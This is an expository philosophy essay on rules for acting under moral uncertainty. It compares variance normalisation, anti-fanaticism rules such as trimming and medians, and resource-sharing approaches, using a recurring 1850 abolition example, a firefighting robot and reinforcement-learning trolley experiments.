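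MacAskill and colleagues answer that a scale isn't arbitrary if it gives theories "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence have equal influence over a wide range of decisions. They think Lockhart's scale fails this test. In their example, a murderer comes to a woman's door, and she could save her family by lying. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion people in agony to ten billion lives saved. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist view on which every act is either permissible or forbidden. If both scales have the same length, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

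Their alternative is to equalise the variance, a standard measure of spread, across views. The variance of a view's scores is the average of their squared distances from the view's average score, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. To normalise an option's score, one subtracts the view's average score and divides by the standard deviation. MEC then uses the normalised scores.

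Suppose there are 100 options. A view that scores half of them at 0 and half at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap between its best and worst options is 2 standard deviations. A view that scores one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the gap is about 14 standard deviations. Scaling by standard deviation therefore makes the gap about seven times as large for the second view as for the first, whereas Lockhart would make the two gaps equal.

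This may still not be enough to let the woman lie. Suppose that the lie would save four people and that absolutism forbids half of her options. The options used to measure the spread of her utilitarian scale include some with ten billion lives at stake. These increase the standard deviation, so four lives count for very little. Even if she has only 1 per cent credence in absolutism, it still prevails unless fewer than about 4 in 10^16 of those options have stakes that large.

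### Why variance?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give two mathematical arguments for choosing variance over other measures of spread. One starts from a view that is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on any decision. The further a view's scores are from indifference, the more influence it has. If one plots the scores as a point, with an axis for each option, the straight-line distance from indifference is proportional to the standard deviation. Views with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence. But the argument depends on using straight-line distance, and another common measure leads back to Lockhart's scale.

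The other argument is based on voting power. Here, a view's influence is how much adding a tiny amount of credence to it would improve the expected decision, on the view's own normalised scale, when we don't know how the person divides the rest of their credence. Under some assumptions about how the rest might be divided, only variance normalisation gives every view equal influence. If influence is instead just the chance of changing the decision, regardless of how much the change matters, equal influence requires normalising by a different measure of spread.

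Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that variance is the best choice among methods of this kind. A collaborator on the project sounded less satisfied in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, writing that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Giving theories equal say may also be the wrong aim. It's hard to see how one could be unfair to a theory in the way one can be unfair to a person. If a decision matters little according to a theory, one should presumably represent it that way. For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues reserve variance normalisation for theories that can't be compared. Someone in 1850 who could compare her two views and found that S was 40 would lose that information by rescaling them.

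Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are open to rescaling even comparable theories to prevent fanaticism. They describe someone with a credence of one in a million in the view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both her theories place the same value on saving a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. Rescaling would reduce that view's influence, but it would also reduce the influence of an abolitionist view that correctly judged the stakes to be enormous.

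### Fifteen delegates for a compromise

In the 1850 parliament, the majority's scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 average 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The abolitionists' scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

| Option | Majority, normalised | Abolitionists, normalised | Total with 5 abolitionist delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep slavery | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0.71 |
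| Gradual emancipation | 0.59 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Immediate abolition | −1.41 | 1.22 | −1.28 |

Slavery continues. Moving from slavery to gradual emancipation lowers the majority's score by 0.22 and raises the abolitionists' by 1.22. This increases the total only if the abolitionists' credence is more than 0.18 times the majority's, or about 15 per cent. On Lockhart's scale they would need about 17 per cent, so the more sophisticated method makes little difference here.

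Immediate abolition needs the support of about 62 per cent of the delegates to win. With 55 of the 100 delegates, the abolitionists would have a majority but would still get only gradual emancipation, because immediate abolition is so much worse for the other side than the compromise. The method favours compromise when a view has a small majority as well as when it has a large minority.

If gradual emancipation isn't available, the abolitionists lose the little the method gave them. With only two options, the average is halfway between the two scores and the standard deviation is half the gap. After normalisation, each view's preferred option therefore scores 1 and the other scores −1, however large the original gap. Keeping slavery gets 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and abolishing it gets −0.9. With 49 delegates the abolitionists would still lose, by 0.02 to −0.02. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove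 that every method that rescales scores by their spread within a single decision becomes majority rule when there are two options.

This is also why Gustafsson counts variance normalisation among the rules that can recommend a plan that is worse by every theory's standards. In the example of the woman about to read a new argument, variance normalisation follows whichever theory the argument favours, as My Favourite Theory does, and leads her to the same bad plan.

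### One decision or all of them

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad version of the method, which avoids this problem in Gustafsson's example. It measures each theory's average variance over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each one was before she had any evidence, and then uses the same scale for every decision. Some decisions can then matter more than others under the same theory. A decision about whether to lie, for instance, can have high stakes for a follower of Kant and low stakes for a utilitarian.

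The broad version could help the abolitionists a great deal. Suppose the majority cares equally about every decision the person might face, while the abolitionists care only about slavery. If slavery is one decision in 100, the abolitionists' average variance falls to a hundredth of what it was and their standard deviation to a tenth, so their normalised scores on slavery become ten times as large.

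| Share of decisions that concern slavery | Effective value of S | Result with 5 abolitionist delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 1.1 | Keep slavery |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | Gradual emancipation |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | Immediate abolition |

The worm view gets no such advantage, because it applies to most of what a person does. That was also true in a moral parliament, but here the abolitionists don't need anything to trade.

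A moral parliament favours any view on which only one issue matters. A view with a credence of one in a thousand could obtain a similar compromise if only one decision in 33,000 mattered on that view. The rarer the decision, the more power the view has when the decision comes up, and this power has no limit. The view would leave all other decisions alone, but that is little reassurance if the one it controls is irreversible.

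The broad version is also hard to apply, because the person in 1850 would have to know roughly where each policy on slavery falls among all the options she might ever have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, but say they are giving a standard for what is correct under moral uncertainty, not rules for people to try to follow in practice.

### Trolleys on a grid

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built variance normalisation into software agents for their 2021 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. The agents learned by trial and error in very small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square to the right at each step, towards X people on the track. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track and hits a bystander. In other versions, the agent can push a large man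 into the trolley's path, sometimes after lying to a guard who protects him.

The agents divided their credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only the harm the agent causes. In the basic problem, diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories. Doing nothing harms X people, so it scores −X on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. Ecoffet and Lehman thought a good method should make the agent more willing to divert the trolley as X grows, even when credence in utilitarianism is fairly low.

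They compared two methods. In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with a fixed budget to spend on votes for or against each action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The learners train against each other, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no learner could do better by changing only its own votes.

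The voting budget explains why the number of people on the track didn't affect the outcome of Nash voting in a single trolley problem but did in a pair. A theory that faces only one decision uses its whole budget even if it has little at stake, so the theory with more credence wins. When one budget had to cover two problems, and the number of people in the second was unknown in advance, the theories saved votes if the first trolley threatened only a few people.

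The other method, variance voting, calculates each theory's votes by dividing its scores by their standard deviation, rather than letting the theories choose their votes. Variance voting took account of X even in a single trolley problem with only two options, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over the situations that the agent could encounter, as in the broad version of the method. A trolley heading for many people could therefore count for more than one heading for a few.

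They tested compromise with a version that had three options.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable second choice for both theories. Apart from a few artefacts of training, Nash voting never chose it when each theory had trained against the opponent it would face. Variance voting chose it whenever the two credences were fairly close. If X is 5 and one normalises over only these three options, variance voting diverts the trolley when credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 per cent, so a theory with 5 per cent credence would get nothing.

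### An option that nobody wants

Variance voting did badly when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harmed a great many people. The option scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. It would never be the best choice under either theory, yet adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected.

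In a single choice with X at 5 and no doomsday option, the agent diverts the trolley when credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. Adding the doomsday option makes the utilitarian scores run from −1 to −300 and raises their standard deviation to 140, so saving four lives by diverting the trolley is worth only 0.03 on the normalised scale. The deontological standard deviation is only 4.5, so deontology's preference for doing nothing is worth 0.22. The agent now needs credence in utilitarianism above about 89 per cent to divert the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman note that one could delete an option that is worse on every theory, but they don't see how to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

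The 1850 parliament has the same weakness. Suppose someone adds the option of reviving the Atlantic slave trade, which the majority scores at 0.5 and the abolitionists at −2. Both sides would rather keep slavery as it is than revive the trade. But adding the option increases the spread of the abolitionists' scores, which raises the credence they need to secure gradual emancipation from 15 per cent to about 37 per cent.

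Adding an option that nobody wants can also help the abolitionists. Suppose the new option is a ruinous war that frees nobody, which the majority scores at −10 and the abolitionists at 0. This widens the spread of the majority's scores, so its objection to gradual emancipation counts for less. The abolitionists then need less than 2 per cent, and their 5 delegates get the compromise. A crank view with 5 delegates and the same scores would get it too. Whoever writes the list of options could therefore decide whether a small minority succeeds, without changing anyone's credence or adding an option that anyone would choose.

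*Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that a better scale can't solve this problem, because normalisations face the same kind of conflict that Arrow's theorem describes for voting systems. Normalisations that respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator are also vulnerable to lying, so if the views belong to different people, each person has a reason to misreport their scores.

Ecoffet and Lehman didn't claim that either method was best. They also worried, but hadn't tested, that under Nash voting a theory might learn to create emergencies for its rivals to make them use up their votes. The experiments show how the rules behave in tiny worlds with scores chosen by hand, and offer no evidence about agents that must work out the stakes for themselves.

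### Measuring fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues thought the debate lacked an exact definition of fanaticism. Their definition starts with the idea of a dominant group of theories. A group is dominant if on its own it would rank the options the same way as all the theories together, and the remaining theories would rank them differently. Dominance can be harmless, as when a theory with 1 per cent credence breaks the tie between two others that have almost equal credence and opposite preferences.

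A rule is dangerous if a small group can always take over. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any set of options, one can add new theories with a total credence of at most k that become dominant. If a rule is 0.3-fanatical but not fanatical at any lower level, a group with 30 per cent of the credence can take over, but a much smaller one can't. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k above zero is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

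In their firefighting robot example, a theory with 1 per cent credence determines the robot's choice under MEC, which is a case of domination. They prove that MEC is Pascalian, meaning that a theory with any credence, however small, can determine MEC's ranking of the options if its stakes are large enough.

By this definition, abolitionism is dominant in the 1850 parliament when S is 40. MEC ranks immediate abolition first, gradual emancipation second and slavery last, which matches the 5 delegates' ranking and reverses the majority's. The definition measures how much power a small group can have, so MEC's best result falls in the same category as the robot's choice.

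Szabo and colleagues also prove that maximin is Pascalian. Maximin picks the option whose lowest score from any theory is highest, regardless of credence. The robot goes right again, because −1,000 is better than −10,000. In 1850, slavery and immediate abolition each have a lowest score of 0, so maximin selects gradual emancipation, and it would do so even if the abolitionists had one delegate in a million. However, maximin is vulnerable only to theories that assign low scores. A theory that scores every option very highly has no influence, because none of its scores is the lowest for any option.

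### Trimming the extremes

Statisticians have a standard way to keep a few extreme values from distorting an average: they remove those values first. Szabo and colleagues adapt this method to moral theories. For each option, they rank the theories from lowest to highest by the score each gives that option. They remove theories from the bottom as long as the total credence removed is no more than k, do the same at the top, and take the weighted average of the rest. The option with the highest trimmed average wins.

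With k at 10 per cent, the rule removes the robot's deontological theory because it gives both rooms their lowest scores and has only 1 per cent credence. The left room then scores −1 and the right room −2, so the robot goes left, as nearly everyone it serves would want.

Choosing the option with the highest weighted median takes trimming to its limit. An option's weighted median is its middle score, with at most half the credence on theories that score the option higher and at most half on theories that score it lower. The robot's medians are also −1 for left and −2 for right, so it goes left.

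Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed average isn't fanatical at any level up to k, but is fanatical at every level above k. The median isn't fanatical at any level below one half.

| Rule | Credence at which a group can always take over | Robot | 1850 parliament, with S at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEC | Any, however small | Right room | Immediate abolition |
| Maximin | Any, however small | Right room | Gradual emancipation |
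| Trimmed average, k = 10% | Above 10% | Left room | Keep slavery |
| Highest median | None below 50% | Left room | Keep slavery |

The last column shows the drawback of this protection. Trimming at 10 per cent removes the 5 abolitionists' scores for every option, so the parliament decides as if they weren't there. The result would be the same if their scores were 40 or 40 million times as large. The median can exclude even larger minorities. As long as the majority votes as a bloc, the middle score is always the majority's, even if the abolitionists have 49 delegates.

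Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the less fanatical a rule is, the less it responds to stakes, and that when one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others no matter what is at stake. They grant that this "may seem a steep price to avoid fanaticism". They suggest that the best rule is probably a trimmed one with a moderate k, and leave the choice of k to future work.

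A moderate k doesn't produce moderate influence, because trimming either removes a view or leaves its stakes unchanged. If k is 4 per cent, the rule can't remove the abolitionists, who have 5 per cent credence, so they keep their full weight and stakes. The trimmed average is then the same as MEC, and with S at 40 they get immediate abolition. If k is 5 per cent, the rule removes them and they have no influence.

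A group can also survive by being slightly too large for the rule to remove all of it. Suppose that abolitionism has 5 per cent credence and scores slavery, gradual emancipation and immediate abolition at −20, 0 and 20. A more radical form of abolitionism has 6 per cent and scores them at −200, 0 and 200. The remaining 89 per cent scores them at 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5. With k at 10 per cent, the rule removes the radicals from the first and last options, because they have the most extreme scores. Removing the moderates too would bring the total to 11 per cent, so they keep their full stakes and immediate abolition wins. Without the radicals, the rule would have removed the moderates and kept slavery. Two fringe views about worms could help each other in the same way.

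Trimming and medians also require comparing the theories' zero points, which MEC doesn't. Adding 100 to every score on one theory doesn't change which option is best under MEC, because every option's total rises by the same amount. But it can move that theory from the bottom of the list to the top and so change which theories the rule removes. The person in 1850 would need to know how the two views' zero points and units compare. Szabo and colleagues assume she can know both.

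### Ignoring very small credences

A simpler rule is to ignore every view with a credence below some minimum, such as 1 per cent, and apply MEC to the rest. This looks ideal in the 1850 example, because the 5 abolitionists count in full and win immediate abolition when S is 40, while the worm view, with a credence of one in a million, is ignored.

But the rule works only because the minimum happens to fall between the person's credences in abolitionism and the worm view. If her credence in abolitionism were 0.9 per cent, the rule would ignore that view completely, and if her credence in the worm view were 1.1 per cent, nothing would limit its influence. At one step in the chain of views from abolitionism to the worms, the minimum makes a tiny fall in credence outweigh any increase in the stakes, and nothing about the views on either side explains why this should happen there.

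The rule also needs a definition of what counts as one view. If the abolitionists' 5 per cent is divided equally among ten versions, resting on scripture, natural rights, the general welfare and so on, each has 0.5 per cent and none of them counts under the rule. Grouping views that agree about slavery would avoid this, but those views may disagree about tariffs or animals, so the grouping would have to change from one decision to the next. Trimming handles this better because it starts with the most extreme scores and removes theories until their combined credence reaches k. With k at 4 per cent, it would remove eight of the ten versions and leave two, which would keep their full stakes and have a combined credence of 1 per cent.

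### Later work on machines

Two more recent papers take other approaches. *Accounting for Context*, by Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, adjusts the credences to reflect how reliable each theory is in the situation at hand, rather than trimming extreme theories. It returns to the firefighting robot, now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics later, and the right room an unconscious patient.

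The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so utilitarianism gets a reliability of only 0.1 for the left room. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.1 gives 0.06 for utilitarianism, while deontology stays at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Another version of the adjustment uses the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room after rescaling. With that version and the paper's scores, MEC ranks the right room higher, by 1.2 to 0.2, but it would also do so without any adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6.

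In 1850, an adjustment like this could change the result. Suppose S is 40 and the person halves the reliability of the abolitionist view for immediate abolition, because nobody knows what would follow it. The total for immediate abolition falls from 2 to about 1.03, and gradual emancipation wins with 1.855. Someone who wanted to delay abolition could easily argue for such a discount. The method isn't a reliable defence against fanaticism either. Szabo and Modgil use MEC as their main rule and don't allow a reliability of zero, so a view with a tiny credence can still prevail if its stakes are large enough.

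Szabo and Modgil also prove that if a theory can have different credences for different options, the rule can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In their example, one form of utilitarianism scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3, so both rank the left room higher. But the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted totals are therefore 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, and the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. That explains how the result arises, but it doesn't justify entering a room that both theories rank lower.

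*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a paper on machines that plan several steps ahead, ranks moral theories by how strongly the people concerned believe in them, without using numerical credences. Any consideration under a higher-ranked theory takes priority over every consideration under a lower-ranked one, so a fringe theory at the bottom can't override the others, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Theories can share a rank, in which case a separate procedure chooses between their recommendations. In 1850, abolitionism would rank below the views that accepted slavery, and it could affect the decision only where two options were equally good according to those views. The majority gives each of the three policies a different score, so the abolitionists would have no influence.

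## The case for giving each view its own share of resources

Under the rules described so far, the abolitionists get something only if they win the decision or the majority gives way. Some philosophers would instead divide the person's money and time among her moral views in proportion to her credences, and let an imaginary representative of each view spend its share. Someone with 5 per cent credence in abolitionism would put 5 per cent of her resources towards ending slavery, whether or not the majority's 95 delegates agreed.

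### Sixty per cent to health, forty to the future

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes an investment banker who plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40 per cent in a theory that favours charities that help future generations by fighting climate change. Each theory ranks the other's charity second, and they agree about everything else. Lloyd thinks she should give 60 per cent to global health and 40 per cent to fighting climate change, a response he calls Proportionality.

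Under My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should give everything to health. The same is true under MEC if each charity is five times as good as the other according to the theory that favours it. Moving 1 per cent of the money from the future to health then gains 4 units on the first theory and loses 4 on the second. Weighted by credence, the gain is 2.4 and the loss is 1.6. The same calculation applies to each further 1 per cent, so all the money goes to health.

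The Nash rule can recommend the 60–40 split, but Lloyd shows that it stops doing so if one theory is more cautious about risk than the other. Suppose the health theory values a fraction of the budget at the square root of that fraction. It values a guaranteed 36 per cent of the budget as highly as a 60 per cent chance of the whole budget. If the fallback is a lottery weighted by credence, the Nash rule gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money for being cautious.

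Plant (2022) independently arrived at a similar approach in *Wheeling and dealing* and called it internal bargaining. Lloyd and Plant then developed the idea with Patrick Kaczmarek in a paper for the journal *Ergo*. Kaczmarek and colleagues begin with the intuition that a donor torn between two causes should split the money, and add that philanthropists already act on it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for example, follows a policy of "worldview diversification", putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds plausible, with billions of dollars at stake.

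Open Philanthropy's practice of dividing money among worldviews is weaker evidence for this approach than the sums involved make it seem. Its worldviews mix moral questions with factual ones, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call its stated rationale somewhat imprecise. Plant points out that a donor with no moral doubts might also split her money, because the first million given to a cause often does more good than the tenth.

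The intuition could also be a bias, because dividing things up feels prudent even when there is no good reason to do it. Lloyd cites research on investors choosing among pension funds. Those offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four share funds often put four-fifths into shares. Lloyd answers that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about splitting investments, but this will not persuade someone who lacks the intuition about the banker.

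### A market between moral views

Kaczmarek and colleagues also want to explain when splitting is the wrong response. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory's representative owns a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares separately, which is the disagreement point, or sign a contract with one another, which they do only if each of them prefers it to separate spending. If several contracts meet this condition, the Nash formula determines which one they sign. The formula gives every representative the same exponent, because credence has already determined the size of their shares.

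In the banker's case, no contract would help both sides. The health representative can offer nothing that the climate representative values more than climate spending, so each spends its own share and the split is 60–40.

Splitting goes wrong when the two halves cancel out. Suppose Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or bed nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the theories score the result as follows:

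- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the result is worth 0 under both theories, the same as if Jane had done nothing. If all the money goes to bed nets, the result is worth 3 under both. Neither representative would buy nets on its own, because its half of the money is worth 5 to it when spent on its favourite charity and only 1.5 when spent on nets. With a contract they both buy nets, and the Nash formula selects that contract.

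A small minority gets much less from this sort of contract. If Jane has 95 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 5 per cent in anti-natalism, separate spending scores 9 for utilitarianism and −9 for anti-natalism. By the same formula, the best contract puts about 89 per cent of her money into fertility and 11 per cent into nets, which scores about 9.2 and −8.6. The anti-natalists' share cancels only a little of what they oppose.

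A critic can object that the theory assumes initial shares should match credences, which is what it was supposed to explain. Trade makes everyone better off from any starting point, including one where a single representative owns nearly everything, so the benefits of trade don't justify any particular initial shares. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences to set bargaining power rather than initial shares, and the division of resources results from the bargaining.

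Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that they build Proportionality in as the default. They defend this by arguing that the market analogy gives them a principled disagreement point, in which each party keeps what it owns, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. Lloyd adds that moral doubt resembles the economic problem of scarcity, because a banker with unlimited money could satisfy both theories. One can also reply that every rule has to give credence some role at the outset. Bostrom assumes that parliamentary seats are allocated in proportion to credence, and it is at least as natural to give a view 80 per cent of the money if one is 80 per cent confident in it.

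The reply shows that the assumption is no worse than those of rival approaches, but the proportional split is still an assumption. Kaczmarek and colleagues derive only the exceptions to it, such as the bed nets, and those would follow from other starting shares too.

### What a fixed share prevents

Plant's main argument for internal bargaining is that it limits fanaticism. In his example, a donor is about to give to a malaria charity when someone shows her evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a certain religion. She has almost no credence in the religion, but if it is true, each conversion saves a soul from eternal damnation. Under MEC, she should switch. Under internal bargaining, a religion with a credence of one in a million gets a millionth of her budget, however terrible its hell is.

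Plant also uses the example to argue that moral and factual doubt differ. It doesn't seem to him a mistake to take a one in a million chance of saving a billion lives instead of saving one life for certain. It does seem to him a mistake to pay for a religious conversion that has a one in a million chance of being worth a billion lives because the religion might be true. MEC treats the two choices alike. But whether hell exists looks like a factual question, so the contrast may only show that people distrust odd religions.

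The approach also limits how much morality can demand. Someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's view that the rich must give away much of their income would give roughly 10 per cent, or slightly more if her other views also favoured some charitable giving.

The limit has a drawback, which Lloyd raises as an objection to his own theory. Suppose a person moves her credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. This can change nearly every decision under MEC, but it changes nothing under Lloyd's rule, because the new version gets the same credence and so the same share. Lloyd replies that stakes can't be compared between theories, so "a hundred times as much" has no meaning. When somebody says that she now finds stealing outrageous, he takes her to mean that it is worse than she thought *compared with some benchmark*, such as killing.

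On that reading, if a person in 1850 came to see slavery as much worse than before, their abolitionist representative would be more willing to give up other things to end it, but would still have only 5 per cent of the resources to spend.

A fixed share limits how much can be spent on a view's behalf, but not the effects of that spending. If a view has a credence of one in a thousand, its representatives would control a million dollars of a billion-dollar fortune, and some things a million dollars can buy are very dangerous. The other representatives might then have to pay them to do something else, which would reward them for being dangerous.

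### Five thousand dollars in 1850

Suppose the person in 1850 has $100,000 to give away and buying one person's freedom costs $500. Her abolitionist representative controls $5,000 and could free ten people. It could also pay for newspapers and lecturers, or put 5 per cent of her working hours into helping people escape.

Giving each view its own share guarantees the abolitionists $5,000, whereas their 5 delegates in the parliament needed a lucky draw or the majority's consent. The amount also doesn't depend on S, the ratio between what the two views have at stake. If a dollar spent on freedom is worth S times as much on the abolitionist view as a dollar spent on the majority's favourite cause is worth on the majority's view, and each view sees no value in the other's cause, MEC gives abolition nothing until S reaches 19. Above that, it gives abolition the whole $100,000, enough to free 200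 people. With separate shares, the worm view, at one in a million, gets ten cents.

Trade could add to the $5,000. In Lloyd's example, a person with equal credence in two theories receives 100 units of a resource now and 100 later. The first theory's favourite use for the resource is available only now, and the second's only later. If each representative spends its own half each time, they score 750 each. If the first decides how to spend everything now and the second decides how to spend everything later, they score 1,100 each. The abolitionist representative could likewise trade its say over schools and hospitals for more money when a chance to act against slavery comes up.

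A person may change her mind during a contract that lasts many years. Lloyd proposes that old contracts should not bind her. At each decision, she works out what the representatives would have agreed if she had always had her present credences and evidence. If arguments she heard in 1855 raised her credence in abolitionism to 0.4, she would from then on act as though the abolitionist representative had owned 40 per cent from the beginning. This removes the worry about settling everything in 1850 with 5 delegates. But a representative that makes a sacrifice now may never receive what it was promised if the person loses confidence in its theory.

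Whether she would hear such arguments depends partly on whether the representatives would fund further study. Plant worries that a representative who expects study to reduce its share will oppose it. Lloyd avoids this by making each representative certain that its own theory is true. In his example, the representatives of two theories could compromise for 900 units each or consult an infallible oracle. Each expects the oracle to endorse its theory, which would then get the full 1,000 units, so each would sacrifice up to 100 units to consult it. By the same reasoning, both sides in 1850 would fund an honest inquiry into slavery if they believed it was honest. Unlike the oracle, though, any real inquiry could be wrong.

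### Buying freedom from oneself

The example assumed that her resources were money, but in 1850 she could also have legally owned people. Suppose she owns twenty and counts them among her resources. The abolitionist representative then gets one of them and frees that person, and the majority representative keeps the other nineteen.

The abolitionist representative could then use its $5,000 to buy and free ten more people from the majority representative, provided the majority view values them only at their price. Eleven people would be free, and nine would remain enslaved. The money would still be hers, and the majority representative could spend it on whatever it liked, including more slaves.

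No abolitionist would accept this as 5 per cent of what morality requires. The property rights approach starts from a list of what the person owns, and abolitionists claim that twenty people on that list should not be there. She could leave people off the list, but then she would have decided the main question in the abolitionists' favour before consulting her credences.

Paying other slaveholders has the same fault. Lloyd illustrates the market approach with a man who knows embarrassing things about someone's private life. The law lets him gossip, so the other person has to pay for his silence. The man is entitled to the payment only if he had the right to talk, and an abolitionist denies that a slaveholder has any right to sell. Many people would still buy a person's freedom if that were the only way to secure it, as they might pay a kidnapper, but they wouldn't think they owed the money.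 Britain accepted the slaveholders' claim when it compensated them.

Buying freedom may also fail in practice, since a slaveholder can use the $500 to buy someone else.

### Demands that can't be divided

Kaczmarek and colleagues agree that Proportionality gives no recommendation in many moral choices. In their version of the trolley problem, a person can stop a trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man, George, in front of it. She has 10 per cent credence that she should push him and 90 per cent that she must not. She can't divide this choice in proportion to her credences, because she either pushes him or doesn't. Even if she could save one of the strangers by dangling George's legs over the track, that would still violate his right completely.

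Splitting resources can fail even when they are divisible. In another of their cases, giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and a person has enough bricks to block one shaft against a flood. If she splits the bricks between the shafts, debris washes into both and all the animals die.

The case for separate shares depends on whether half the action achieves about half of what the view requires. This is usually true when the view requires producing more of some good, such as food, schooling or freed people, but usually not when it requires a prohibition.

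| Demand | Can it be divided? | What a 5 per cent share secures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund campaigns against slavery | Yes | 5 per cent of her giving |
| Buy people's freedom | Yes, by number of people | Ten people, in the example |
| Do not own anyone | By number of people, but each person's claim is whole | One of her twenty, leaving nineteen wrongs |
| Forbid everyone to own slaves | Hardly, since it takes a law | Nothing directly |

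The last demand defines abolition. It requires other people to stop holding slaves, and her budget gives her no authority over them. She can pay for persuasion, but lawmakers decide the outcome. They can meet the demand in part, for instance by freeing only children born after a certain date, though an abolitionist would say that this still wrongs everyone it leaves out.

When a choice can't be divided, Lloyd gives the representatives lottery tickets in proportion to credence, lets them make contracts before the draw, and has the winner decide. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the same rule, so their theory can be applied to the original 1850 parliament. If that lottery is the fallback and the exponents are equal, the Nash formula again gives a 30 per cent chance of gradual emancipation and a 70 per cent chance that slavery continues.

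Lloyd prefers a different rule for choosing a contract, because the Nash formula excludes theories that don't judge gambles by their average score. He considers only contracts that are at least as good for every party as having no contract, and that can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Each party ranks these contracts, and he picks the one whose lowest ranking from any party is as high as possible. In the 1850 case, the eligible contracts give gradual emancipation a chance of between 10 and 50 per cent. The majority prefers 10 and the abolitionists prefer 50, so the rule picks the midpoint, which is again 30.

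Many people would dislike drawing lots over slavery or George's life. The *Ergo* paper's own co-authors disagree about randomising in the trolley case, which one finds plausible and another "wildly unattractive". The paper therefore offers an alternative, in which the person does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. George is then safe from a view with 10 per cent credence. But in 1850 the most probable outcome, at 70 per cent, is that slavery continues, so the abolitionists get nothing.

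Plant suggests that bargains over time could help with indivisible choices. Suppose a person has 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and her other view is fairly indifferent. The representative of the view against meat could get her to choose a salad and give up something later in return. Plant thinks the representative with more credence usually wouldn't simply overpower the other, because it will want cooperation in future. That is a good reason to accommodate a view with 40 per cent of the resources. But the majority in 1850 would have little reason to make concessions on slavery to a view with 5 per cent, because it would lose little if that view refused to cooperate.

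Such bargains also require a rule for which issues belong together, the problem Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised with Jenny's two choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are all the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide both matters at once, so she should bargain over them together. Someone in 1850 who could decide her policies on slavery and tariffs in one plan should also bargain over them together, which would give the abolitionists something to trade. A possible drawback is that a minority view would then have more influence in the mind of someone who was better at planning.

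### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities has built an online tool that lets people compare budget shares with other rules for dividing money. Users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, choose from 19 hypothetical charitable projects and select a rule.

The tool describes each worldview by the weight, from 0 to 1, it gives to different considerations. These cover which creatures matter, whether future people count, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes a life or a society good, and how much risk is acceptable. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and values justice but not pleasure. Each project has a profile of the benefits it produces and a "scale", which is roughly how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects counted. The tool scores each project on each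 worldview by combining the worldview's weights with the project's profile and scale.

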